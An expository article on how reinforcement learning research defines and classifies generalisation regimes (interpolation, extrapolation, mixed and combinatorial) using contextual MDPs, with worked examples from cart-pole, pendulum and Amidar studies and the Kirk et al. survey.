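# Interpolation, extrapolation and mixed regimes: how generalisation is categorised in reinforcement learning

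## Training contexts, test contexts and what it means to generalise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. The agent acts in an environment, which is usually a simulation. For much of the field's history, researchers trained and tested an agent in the same environment. Generalisation concerns tests that differ from the training, such as when a robot has to carry a heavier load or an agent has to play a game level it has never played before. Test conditions can differ from training conditions in many ways and by any amount, so researchers sort these tests into interpolation, extrapolation and a mixture of the two, according to where the new conditions lie relative to the old ones. To do that, they need precise definitions of a "condition" and of success under a new one.

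### The pole on the cart

The example throughout is a small standard problem in which an agent must keep a pole, hinged to a cart, upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium, a software library of such environments, documents one version on its *Cart Pole* page. In this version, the agent receives four numbers at each time step: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps.

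The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, so here a perfect return is 500. Chance can affect the return, so researchers work with the expected return. Many also give later rewards less weight.

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the agent's observations leave out part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP.

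Gravity and pole length are parameters of the transition function, not part of the four-number state. A single MDP fixes both, so changing either one produces a different MDP with the same states and actions. A theory of generalisation has to cover the whole family of these MDPs.

### A family of environments

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) provided a model for such a family in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP (CMDP) assigns an MDP to every possible context, and all of these MDPs share the same states and actions. In their example, the context is a website visitor's age, gender and location. These traits affect the visitor's behaviour and stay constant during the visit, but the site may not know them.

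Most current work takes its definition from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapt a version by Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, in which the context is part of the state. The full state is a pair $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state and $c$ the context. The CMDP also has a set $C$ of possible contexts and a probability distribution $p(c)$ over them. One condition keeps the context fixed within an episode:

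$$T((s,c),a)\,((s',c')) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c$$

In words, no action $a$ can move the agent from one context to another. For example, gravity is set when the episode starts and stays the same until the pole falls. Hallak and colleagues had objected to merging static variables into the state because this splits it into unconnected pieces, which they thought a wasteful way to describe the problem. Under the survey's condition, the pieces remain unconnected, but a context that the agent cannot observe becomes an ordinary case of partial observability and needs no separate theory.

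A context can be a random seed, a label or a list of parameter values. For the cart, the context consists of gravity and pole length, and each of these is a factor. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) used a default context with gravity 9.8 and pole length 0.5. For training, they drew 100 contexts uniformly, with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and pole length between 0.35 and 0.75.

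Both factors change the dynamics, or how states follow one another. A context may also alter the reward, the observations or the starting state. For example, moving a goal from the agent's left to its right changes the reward for each step but not the dynamics, while a different colour scheme or camera angle changes only what the agent observes. When Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation, they found variation in the starting state in 42 of them, in observations in 29, in reward in 20 and in dynamics in 19. They attribute this to engineering, since rearranging or recolouring a scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Later work on contexts puts more emphasis on dynamics. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from 2026, gives a robot's mass, its payload and the surface under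 it as typical contexts. An agent described as generalising in one part of this literature may therefore have shown an ability that is not tested in the other.

### Visible and hidden context

A context is visible if the agent's observations include it and hidden otherwise. In the standard cart problem, gravity and pole length are hidden.

*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) proves that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if it takes the context as an input. In the paper's example, the same action from the same state earns a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another, where a different action would have been better. A policy that takes only the state as input must act identically in both contexts, so it is wrong in at least one. A policy without the context as an input can still be optimal if the best action never differs between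 contexts, or if the observations reveal the context. For instance, camera images of the cart show the length of the pole but not the strength of gravity.

An agent can also infer a hidden context by acting. For example, a pole topples faster under stronger gravity. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train a separate component to do this. It takes a short window of recent observations and actions, learns to predict the next observation, and passes a summary of the inferred context to the policy. Outside the training range, their agent often did better than agents that received the true context as an input.

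That result is less odd than it sounds, because giving agents the context has helped in some tests and not in others. Benjamins and colleagues appended it to the observations. This helped a simulated walker under varying viscosity but made no meaningful difference to average performance on a pendulum. On the cart, with gravity and pole length varying together, the agent without the context did much better. They suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out, which is physically plausible because stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster and a longer pole makes it fall more slowly. The theorem is about the best possible policy and does not establish what a network will learn from two extra inputs.

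Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent trained on a small number of contexts is left uncertain about the rules it will meet at test time, even if it observes the full state. This uncertainty in effect makes the problem partially observable.

### Training set, test set and objective

To set up a test, a researcher picks a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$ from the possible contexts. Restricting the CMDP $M$ to one of these sets, written $M|_{C_{\text{train}}}$ or $M|_{C_{\text{test}}}$, means discarding all other contexts and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose gravity can be 4.9, 9.8 or 19.6, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A training set with only the two lower values has a total probability of 0.75, so their rescaled probabilities are one third and two thirds.

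Write $R(\pi, M)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$, averaged over the contexts of $M$ according to their probabilities. The objective is then

$$J(\pi) = R(\pi, M|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

The agent may interact with the training contexts for a fixed number of steps or episodes, after which training ends. Kirk and colleagues call this problem zero-shot policy transfer, and success at it is zero-shot generalisation. Their main illustration is Procgen, a suite of video games with algorithmically generated levels. The agent trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels, and its score is its expected return over the full distribution of levels.

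In the zero-shot setting, a policy may still use everything that has happened so far in the current episode. For example, an agent can estimate gravity from its first few pushes and adjust the later ones, but it may not carry what it has learned into another episode.

Besides the test return, papers often report the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training contexts minus the average return on test contexts:

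$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, M|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - R(\pi, M|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

In an invented example, a policy for the cart earns 500, 490 and 480 in three equally likely training contexts, and 400 and 180 in two equally likely test contexts. The averages are 490 and 290, so the gap is 200. A policy that drops the pole after 20 steps in every context has a gap of zero, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues recommend the gap only as a supplement to the test return.

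### The same distribution or another

The definitions do not specify how the test contexts relate to the training contexts. In same-distribution testing, the researcher draws different training and test contexts from the same distribution, as with Procgen's levels.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the average return over a limited number of training contexts only estimates the average over the whole distribution, and that an agent that maximises this estimate typically overfits to the sample. Preventing this can require many contexts. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used a platform game called CoinRun, agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000.

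The opposite can also happen, when a test is so close to the training that it no longer discriminates. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to language models that answer exam and mathematics questions. On the HeadQA question set, one model's score rose from 52.2% to 75.2% after training on the official training questions. Training on the test questions themselves brought it to 75.6%, only 0.4 percentage points higher. The same methods performed poorly, however, when the questions shifted in distribution or difficulty.

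Out-of-distribution testing draws the test contexts from a different distribution than the training contexts. An agent that trained with gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 might be tested at 19.6. The practical case researchers cite most is a robot that learns in simulation and then has to work in the physical world. An out-of-distribution context can still be a case of interpolation. If training used only very low and very high gravity, a medium value has zero probability under the training distribution but lies between values the agent has experienced. Some recent papers nevertheless treat in-distribution testing as equivalent to interpolation and out-of-distribution testing as equivalent to extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, a 2026 paper, labels one evaluation set both in-distribution and interpolation, and another both out-of-distribution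 and extrapolation.

### Why a test in the training environment misleads

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues made the early case against judging methods on a single environment. Someone who designs a learning algorithm can usually run the simulator and try out settings without limit, so the design comes to reflect knowledge of that environment. In the extreme case, the designer builds in the optimal policy from the start. On the Mountain Car benchmark, such a program would beat every competitor that actually learns. Whiteson and colleagues called this problem environment overfitting and proposed evaluating agents on many environments drawn from a stated distribution. In a helicopter hovering task, for example, the wind velocity would change from trial to trial.

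They also showed that testing in a single environment can hide a learning method's advantage. They compared a method that works out the range of its observations as it goes with one that uses a fixed range wide enough for every environment. They tuned both on 25 sampled environments and tested them on 100 others. The adaptive method clearly did better, and it roughly matched a third method that received the correct range in advance. In a single environment this advantage disappears, because the designer can look up the range.

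Their agents kept learning during the test, so the test measured the learning algorithm. Zero-shot testing measures the policy that training produces, and the case against using a single environment is at least as strong there. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-style game scored close to the maximum on that level and often below a random policy on others.

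How much performance drops in a new context depends on which factor changes and on what the agent observes. Prasanna and colleagues trained some agents only on the default cart and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert trained for a similar context. With numerical observations, these agents scored 1.000 at other pole lengths between 0.35 and 0.75, and 0.995 outside that range. With camera images, they scored 0.677 within the range and 0.059 outside it. Changes in gravity barely affected the agents using images, which scored 1.000 within the corresponding gravity range and 0.938 outside it. These differences would not appear in tests at the default length alone, and averaging the scores over all the test contexts would hide most of them.

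Researchers therefore report results by regime. In interpolation, the test contexts lie inside the region that training covered, as with gravity 12.25 and a pole of 0.6. In extrapolation, they lie outside it, as with gravity 19.6 and a pole of 1.0. In the mixed regime, at least one factor is outside its training range and at least one other is inside, as with gravity 19.6 and a pole of 0.5.

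## Early definitions of interpolation and extrapolation

Two papers from late 2018 defined interpolation and extrapolation precisely for reinforcement learning, but in different ways. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) distinguished them by environment parameters, such as mass and length. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguished them by whether any policy could have reached a state from the starting positions used in training. The regimes introduced above follow the first approach.

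### Three versions of one environment

Packer and colleagues wanted a common test bed because each research group at the time used its own environments, variations and protocol. They adapted six simulated control tasks. Four are small classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging the tip of a two-link arm upwards (Acrobot) and keeping a pendulum upright (Pendulum). In the other two, HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated body must walk. They varied the dynamics and kept the goals and rewards fixed.

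Each task has three versions. In D (deterministic), the parameters keep their default values. In R (random), each parameter takes a new value every episode, drawn uniformly from an interval around its default. In E (extreme), each parameter also takes a new value every episode, but the value comes from one of two intervals on either side of the interval in R.

Pendulum has two parameters, length and mass, which both default to 1. In R, each lies between 0.75 and 1.25. In E, each lies between 0.5 and 0.75 or between 1.25 and 1.5. On a plot of length against mass, D is a point, R is a square around it, and E consists of four smaller squares that touch R at its corners. With $d$ parameters, R is a $d$-dimensional box and E is a set of $2^d$ boxes.

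D stands for the fixed environment of conventional research, R for the conditions in which training is feasible, and E for edge cases that an agent must handle in use but never meets in training. Packer and colleagues set the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D with PPO, a popular learning algorithm, would struggle at the corners of R and fail completely at the outermost corners of E. The boundary between R and E therefore depends partly on where PPO failed in 2018.

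### Nine pairs and three scores

Each agent trains on one version and is scored on one version, which gives nine pairs. DR, for example, means training on D and testing on R. Only five of the nine enter the summary scores:

| | Test on D | Test on R | Test on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on D | default | extrapolation | extrapolation |
| Train on R | not used | interpolation | extrapolation |
| Train on E | not used | not used | not used |

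The underlying measure is the success rate, or the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reaches a stated goal. On Pendulum, the goal is to stay within 60 degrees of upright for the last 100 of 200 steps. The default score is the success rate on DD and the interpolation score is the success rate on RR. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates:

$$\text{Extrapolation} = (DR \times DE \times RE)^{1/3}$$

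RR is a same-distribution test, since the training and test contexts both come from R.

Packer and colleagues compared six algorithms: A2C and PPO, which are standard, and the four combinations of these with two schemes designed to improve generalisation. The first scheme, EPOpt, is meant to produce a robust policy. After an initial phase, it trains only on the tenth of episodes with the lowest reward. The second, RL², is meant to produce an adaptive policy, using a network whose memory persists over two episodes in the same context. The RL² agents trained for 7,500 pairs of episodes and the others for 15,000 single episodes. Each test covered 1,000 episodes, which for RL² were the second episodes of 1,000 pairs. The RL² agents thus had a practice episode in each test context, which the zero-shot setting does not allow.

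The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks and five runs. Unlike a feed-forward network, a recurrent network has a memory of earlier steps.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.25 | 72.22 | 60.76 |
| PPO | feed-forward | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.51 | 41.03 | 21.59 |
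| EPOpt-A2C | feed-forward | 2.46 | 7.68 | 2.35 |
| EPOpt-A2C | recurrent | 9.91 | 20.89 | 5.42 |
| EPOpt-PPO | feed-forward | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| EPOpt-PPO | recurrent | 5.51 | 15.40 | 9.99 |
| RL²-A2C | recurrent | 45.79 | 46.32 | 33.54 |
| RL²-PPO | recurrent | 22.22 | 29.93 | 21.36 |

Extrapolation is lower than interpolation in every row. Part of the difference may come from tuning, because Packer and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version it had trained on. Agents trained on R therefore used settings chosen for R, which favours RR over RE.

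Their main conclusion was that the standard algorithms generalised better overall than the specialised schemes. EPOpt-PPO with a feed-forward network was the exception, but it beat PPO only on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and did worse on the other three tasks. The practice episode did not help RL²-A2C. When they reduced each trial to a single episode, its average extrapolation score rose from 33.54 to 55.76.

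These rankings are out of date, and the low recurrent scores in the table are poor evidence of what agents with memory can do. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) retested recurrent agents on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where such agents had done badly in 2018. They used a different learning algorithm and gave the part of the agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates their value separate recurrent networks. On Hopper, their agent matched the 2018 result for feed-forward EPOpt-PPO in interpolation and beat it in extrapolation. Implementation details made a large difference. For example, training on stretches of 5 steps instead of 64 raised extrapolation success on Hopper from 29.2% to 41.5%.

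### What the averages conceal

Feed-forward A2C and PPO had almost the same default score, 78.14 and 78.22, but they did poorly on different tasks. A2C succeeded in 15.46% of default Hopper episodes and PPO in 85.54%. On default Pendulum, A2C always succeeded and PPO never did.

PPO's failure to learn the familiar version of Pendulum accounts for nearly all of its deficit in extrapolation relative to A2C. The two algorithms' averages over six tasks differ by 15.4 percentage points. On Pendulum, A2C has an extrapolation score of 90.27 and PPO has 0, which accounts for 15.0 of those points. Averaged over the other five tasks, the two algorithms score about the same, so the overall averages don't show that A2C copes better with unfamiliar physics in general.

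On MountainCar, by contrast, feed-forward A2C seemed to improve as conditions moved away from training, scoring 79.78 by default, 84.10 in interpolation and 89.72 in extrapolation. Packer and colleagues suspected that E contains mostly easy settings there, such as a light car with a strong push, and a map of the rewards across the parameter ranges supported this. The ranges themselves also make it plausible. The push varies from 0.0005 to 0.005 in R, while E adds the intervals from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and from 0.005 to 0.01. The upper interval is more than twelve times as wide as the lower one, so uniform sampling over the two gives the car a stronger push than any in R about 93% of the time.

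### Two kinds of training in one extrapolation score

DR and DE measure how an agent trained in a single environment performs in others. RE measures how an agent trained in a range of environments performs in conditions outside that range. RE is closer to how a developer would prepare an agent for varied conditions, but the extrapolation score does not report it separately.

In a hypothetical example, one agent has success rates of 90% on DR, 20% on DE and 40% on RE, and another has 40%, 20% and 90%. Both agents get an extrapolation score of 41.6. A developer who can train on a range should prefer the second agent, because after such training it succeeds in 90% of extreme episodes, while the first succeeds in 40%.

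The geometric mean makes the pooling more severe, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. This probably happened to feed-forward PPO on Pendulum, which had an extrapolation score of 0. After training on D, it failed in every default episode, so it would be no surprise if it also failed on DR and DE. Either failure would make the extrapolation score 0, whatever happened on RE. Training on R did sometimes work, giving an interpolation score of 31.80 with a standard deviation of 40.11 over the five runs.

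Counting DR as extrapolation also doesn't fit well with the verbal definition. Packer and colleagues describe interpolation as testing on parameters "similar to those seen during training" and extrapolation as testing on different ones. A pendulum of length 1.02 and mass 1 is very similar to the default, but for an agent trained on D it counts as extrapolation, since a single training point has no interior. Ni and colleagues later described the extrapolation setting as training on a narrow distribution and testing on another that does not overlap with it. This description fits DE and RE but not DR, because the default lies inside R.

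### The untested half of the Pendulum box

A pendulum of length 1.4 and mass 1 belongs to neither R nor E. Its length is too large for R, but E requires the mass to be extreme as well. The same is true of every context in which only one of the two parameters is outside its R range.

All the lengths and masses in the design fit into a square from 0.5 to 1.5 on both axes, which has an area of 1. R is a square with sides of 0.5, so its area is 0.25. E consists of four squares with sides of 0.25, which also have a total area of 0.25. The remaining half of the larger square consists of four rectangles along the sides of R, and no version of the environment samples from them.

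The share grows with the number of parameters. If R covers the middle half of each parameter's full interval, then R and E each fill $(1/2)^d$ of the box, and the untested share is

$$1 - 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

For the three parameters of Acrobot or HalfCheetah, this comes to three quarters.

In practice, an edge case may be extreme in only some respects, as when a robot carries an unusually heavy load over an ordinary floor. If an agent does well on R and badly on E, we can't tell from those results whether a long pendulum alone would have made it fail, or a heavy one alone, or only a pendulum that was both. The omitted contexts also do not necessarily fall between R and E in difficulty. If two factors offset each other, as gravity and pole length may on the cart, a context with both at an extreme can be easier than one with a single extreme value. Later researchers treated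 these regions as a separate category. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, describes tests that combine extrapolation along one dimension with interpolation along the other.

### A boundary drawn between states

Witty and colleagues based their definitions on what an agent could have encountered, because what it has actually seen depends on its policy, and an outside evaluator may have no record of its training. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher can set aside part of the data for testing, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by acting.

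One early definition divides the states of a single environment into three sets. On-policy states are those the trained agent meets, with more than some small probability, when it follows its own policy from the usual starting states. Off-policy states are those it does not meet in this way but that some other policy would reach from the same starting states. Unreachable states are valid states that no policy reaches from those starting states. Good performance counts as repetition on on-policy states, interpolation on off-policy states and extrapolation on unreachable states.

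"Good performance" has an exact meaning too. Let $q_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. Let $\hat{q}(s,a)$ be the agent's own estimate of that number, and $q^*(s,a)$ the value under the best possible policy. An agent interpolates well if, for every off-policy state and every action,

$$|\hat{q}(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a)| < \delta \quad \text{and} \quad q^*(s,a) - q_\pi(s,a) < \beta$$

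where $\delta$ and $\beta$ are small positive thresholds. The agent must predict its own results accurately and must also come close to the best achievable ones. Extrapolation imposes the same two conditions on unreachable states, and repetition uses a version for on-policy states that does not consider each action separately.

Under this definition, an agent can interpolate without generalising. Witty and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the agent keeps a separate table entry for each state and action. If it explores long enough, it visits every reachable state and fills in the right values, so it satisfies the conditions for repetition and interpolation by memory alone. Only unreachable states are certain to be new to it.

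### The Amidar experiment

To test these ideas, Witty and colleagues built their own version of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each one. Five enemies patrol fixed tracks, and touching one ends the episode. The game always starts in the same position and the enemies move on a fixed schedule, so an agent can do well by learning one route.

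They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate $q$ from the screen image and pick the action with the highest estimate. Training rewards levelled off after about 50 million actions. To produce off-policy states, they let the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game, or placed it in positions taken from games by humans or by other trained agents. For unreachable states, they changed the game before it began in one of five ways:

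- removing one to four enemies
- moving one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its track
- adding a line segment
- marking one to four segments as already filled
- starting the player somewhere else

The trained agent did badly even where the change should have made little difference. In one example, starting with a single segment already filled in put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude. With filled segments or a new starting position, it mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had covered a single segment. It also consistently overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, whereas in the unmodified game its errors were small and centred on zero.

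A low score in a modified game might only mean that the game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each modification and compared its reward with the original agent's reward in the original game. The new agents reached 94% of that reward with an added segment, 90% with random starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy, so an agent can learn to play these four versions well. With enemies removed, the new agent reached only 14%, although this change should make the game safer. The original agent's result on that modification is therefore hard to interpret as a failure to extrapolate.

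More varied training helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent from human starting positions and in all the unreachable conditions. Smaller networks also helped somewhat, and stopping training early helped slightly.

### One pendulum with two labels

Suppose an agent trains on pendulums of mass 1 with lengths of 0.8 and 1.2, and must then balance one of length 1.0. If interpolation is defined in parameter space, this task qualifies, since 1.0 lies between the two training lengths.

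Under the state definition, the answer depends on where the length appears in the model. In an ordinary MDP, the length is part of the transition function. Witty and colleagues treat a changed transition function as transfer learning, which is outside their three categories, so in that case the test has no label.

In a CMDP, by contrast, the length is the context and so part of the full state. The context stays fixed within an episode, so an agent that starts with a length of 0.8 or 1.2 never reaches a state with a length of 1.0. Every state in a test at 1.0 is therefore unreachable, and the test counts as extrapolation, as would a test at 0.81 or 5.0. Applied to a family of environments in this way, the state definition classes every context absent from training as extrapolation, regardless of its distance from the training contexts.

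The two definitions also differ when the parameters stay the same. Suppose an agent trains and tests on a pendulum of length 1.0, but the test starts with the pendulum spinning at a speed that the trained policy never produces and some other policy would. Under Packer and colleagues' scheme, this can only be classed as the default, because the parameters have not changed, whereas Witty and colleagues class it as interpolation.

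How the Amidar modifications are classified depends on what counts as part of the state. A removed enemy stays absent for the whole episode, just as a pendulum's length stays fixed. Witty and colleagues treat the set of enemies as part of the state and therefore call the removal extrapolation. Someone who treated the number of enemies as a parameter of the game could call the same test a change of context, and would then have to check which numbers had occurred in training.

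Researchers have sometimes conflated the two meanings. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) defines extrapolation as generalisation to unreachable states but cites Packer and colleagues for the term. Charniak's agents walk to a goal on a seven-by-seven grid, and the test goals occupy squares that held no goal in training. All the test states are unreachable, even when a new goal lies between two old ones. After training on 16 layouts, a basic agent finished 28% of the test games. The figure rose to 90% when Charniak redrew the grid so that the agent was always at its centre, and to 100% when he also built the grid's symmetries into the network. An agent with a suitable representation can therefore generalise well to unreachable states.

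The distinction between reachable and unreachable states is still used, for example in *Explore-Go* (2024). Kirk and colleagues' categories, however, apply to contexts, and their survey excludes generalisation to new states within a single MDP.

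## The categories in the survey by Kirk and colleagues

Kirk and colleagues also compare test contexts with training contexts, but they use finer categories. Their survey includes contexts in which only some parameters are extreme, which Packer and colleagues had left out, and adds a category for new combinations of familiar parameter values.

### A class of problems

Kirk and colleagues argue that zero-shot generalisation is a class of problems rather than a single one. To specify one problem, a researcher must choose a CMDP, a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and decide whether the learning algorithm may control how often each training context comes up. Some algorithms use this control to concentrate on the contexts from which the agent learns most. The definitions permit this as long as the agent never trains on a context outside the training set.

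Problems in this class can have very little in common. One is playing new Procgen levels after training on 200 others, and another is treating new patients, where each patient is a context with different responses to tests and drugs. A method that helps with the games may be useless for treating patients, so a claim that a method "improves generalisation" is incomplete unless its author names the problem.

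Kirk and colleagues also suspect that improving performance on some of these problems can worsen it on others. They compare this to the "no free lunch" theorems, in which Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that no optimisation method beats any other on average over all possible problems. They don't prove a version for reinforcement learning, but an invented example shows why something like it must hold. Take two families of carts that behave identically up to a gravity of 14.7. Above that, the second family's controls are reversed, so pushing left moves the cart right. An agent that trains only below 14.7 has the same experience in both families. Whatever policy it learns, if its first push at gravity 19.6 is correct in one family, the same push is wrong in the other. An agent with memory could detect the reversal after a push or two, but nothing in its training would have taught it to check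 for one.

Any success in new contexts depends on some assumption about how they resemble the old ones. Kirk and colleagues want researchers to state that assumption, and they recommend benchmarks for specific problems over a search for one general measure of progress. They also advise reporting results on several test sets instead of a single number. As a starting point, they suggest dividing the test sets by what varies (observations or dynamics, for instance) and by whether the test requires interpolation or extrapolation.

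### Environments and evaluation protocols

The survey treats a benchmark as a combination of an environment, which supplies the possible contexts, and an evaluation protocol. The protocol specifies which contexts are for training and which are for testing, how the agent may sample the training contexts, and how many training steps it gets.

Interpolation and extrapolation are properties of the protocol, so it makes no sense to ask whether an environment such as Pendulum is itself an extrapolation benchmark. In the 2018 Pendulum tests, RR and RE used the same simulator and the same two parameters. RR tested interpolation and RE tested extrapolation only because the researchers drew the test values from different intervals.

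An environment built for another purpose can therefore become a test of generalisation if someone writes a suitable protocol for it. Kirk and colleagues mention several candidates, including RLBench and Meta-World, two collections of simulated robot tasks. A drawback is that two papers can use the same environment with slightly different protocols, each of which may favour a different method. Kirk and colleagues advise researchers to state the exact protocol and to compare a new method with earlier ones under the same protocol.

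An environment allows more protocols when a researcher can control more of the context. If the context is only a random seed, the researcher can choose little except the number of training contexts. If the researcher can set each factor directly, they can train on one value, a few values or a whole range of each factor, and then test inside or outside that range. The categories of interpolation and extrapolation apply to this second kind of environment.

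### Three shapes of training region

Kirk and colleagues illustrate these choices with a three-panel diagram. Each panel plots one factor against another and shows one region of training contexts and several regions where the test contexts could lie.

In the first panel, the researcher picks a range for each factor independently, such as any gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 with any pole length from 0.35 to 0.75 for the cart. The training region is then a rectangle, which is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A test inside the rectangle is interpolation. A test with gravity 19.6 and a pole of 0.5 is extrapolation along a single factor, and one with gravity 19.6 and a pole of 1.0 is extrapolation along both. The survey has no "mixed" regime, and the two-factor tests that later papers call mixed count as extrapolation along a single factor. For more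 than two factors, Kirk and colleagues count how many fall outside their training range and expect difficulty to rise with that number.

The second panel shows linked ranges, where the values that one factor can take depend on the value of the other. Suppose gravity varies over its whole range only while the pole length is between 0.65 and 0.75, and pole length varies over its whole range only while gravity is between 12 and 14.7. The training region is then an L with thick arms, which is not convex. The agent has trained with a gravity of 6 and with a pole length of 0.4, but never with both together. Kirk and colleagues call a test with this pair of values combinatorial interpolation. This can't happen in the first panel, because a rectangle contains every combination of values from its two ranges.

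The third panel also has linked ranges, but the arms are much narrower. In the limit each arm is a line, so gravity varies only when pole length is at one fixed value, and vice versa. According to Kirk and colleagues, an agent trained on these ranges can't learn that the two factors vary independently, which makes every kind of generalisation harder.

Two further choices do not change the general shape of the region. One is the number of training contexts inside it, which determines how densely they cover it. The other is the width of the training range along the factor on which the test will extrapolate. In the survey's example, the number of objects in a task varies. An agent trained with several different numbers of objects should cope better with a new number than an agent always trained with the same number, even if the new number is outside both agents' training ranges.

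In the narrowest category, an agent trains on a single context and is tested on many. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a strong form of generalisation and observe that benchmarks of this type mostly change the task's appearance while keeping the task itself the same. The usual motive is to prepare an agent trained in one simulator for physical settings that look different. The DR and DE tests by Packer and colleagues are an exception, since they also start from a single training context but vary the physics.

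### The friction and gravity example

The survey illustrates the categories with an agent whose contexts consist of a friction coefficient $f$ and a gravity strength $g$. In training, either friction varies from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. On a plot, the training contexts form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1). This is the shape in the third panel, but with arms of zero width.

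Kirk and colleagues give a general rule for classifying test contexts when the training region is not convex. A context inside the training region counts as full interpolation. A context outside that region but inside its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the training contexts, counts as combinatorial interpolation. A context outside the hull counts as extrapolation.

Here the hull is easy to find. The two lines have their ends at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so the hull is the triangle with these three corners. Adding the two coordinates gives 1.5 at the first two corners and 2 at the third. A weighted average of the corners can't have a smaller sum than the smallest of them, and so the hull consists of the contexts with

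$$f \le 1, \quad g \le 1, \quad f + g \ge 1.5$$

For instance, the coordinates of (0.8, 0.8) sum to 1.6, and the point lies inside. It is the average of the three corners with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The survey's examples of combinatorial interpolation are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9). Their sums are 1.0 and 1.4, so both lie outside the hull and are extrapolation by the rule just stated. The second lies outside because the only training context with friction as low as 0.5 has a gravity of 1. Any average that includes another context has higher friction, so no average can have friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9.

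Kirk and colleagues label these examples by a different rule, which also appears in the caption of their diagram. Under this rule, a test is combinatorial interpolation if the agent has seen each factor's value in training but has not seen the values together. Friction 0.5 and gravity 0.9 meet this condition. The condition covers the whole square from 0.5 to 1 on both axes (the product of the two ranges), except for the two training lines.

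The table compares the two rules. The last column gives the label that Kirk and colleagues attach to each context, where they attach one.

| Friction, gravity | Convex hull | Ranges of single factors | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1 | inside (a training context) | both inside | full interpolation |
| 0.8, 0.8 | inside | both inside | none |
| 0.5, 0.9 | outside | both inside | combinatorial interpolation |
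| 0.5, 0.5 | outside | both inside | combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2, 0.5 | outside | friction outside | full extrapolation |
| 1.1, 1.5 | outside | both outside | full extrapolation |

In the context (0.2, 0.5), only friction is out of range, since the agent has trained with a gravity of 0.5. By the diagram's categories, this is extrapolation along a single factor, but Kirk and colleagues group it with (1.1, 1.5) under "full extrapolation" in their example. They evidently use "full" to mean that a context lies entirely outside the training region and its hull. A reader could easily take it to mean that every factor is out of range, which is the more natural reading and applies only to (1.1, 1.5).

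### Hull or ranges

A context inside the hull of the training contexts is always within the range of every factor. The product of the ranges is a box, which is convex and contains all the training contexts, so it also contains their hull. When the hull is smaller than the box, a context can be within every range but outside the hull. In the friction and gravity example, the hull fills exactly half of the box.

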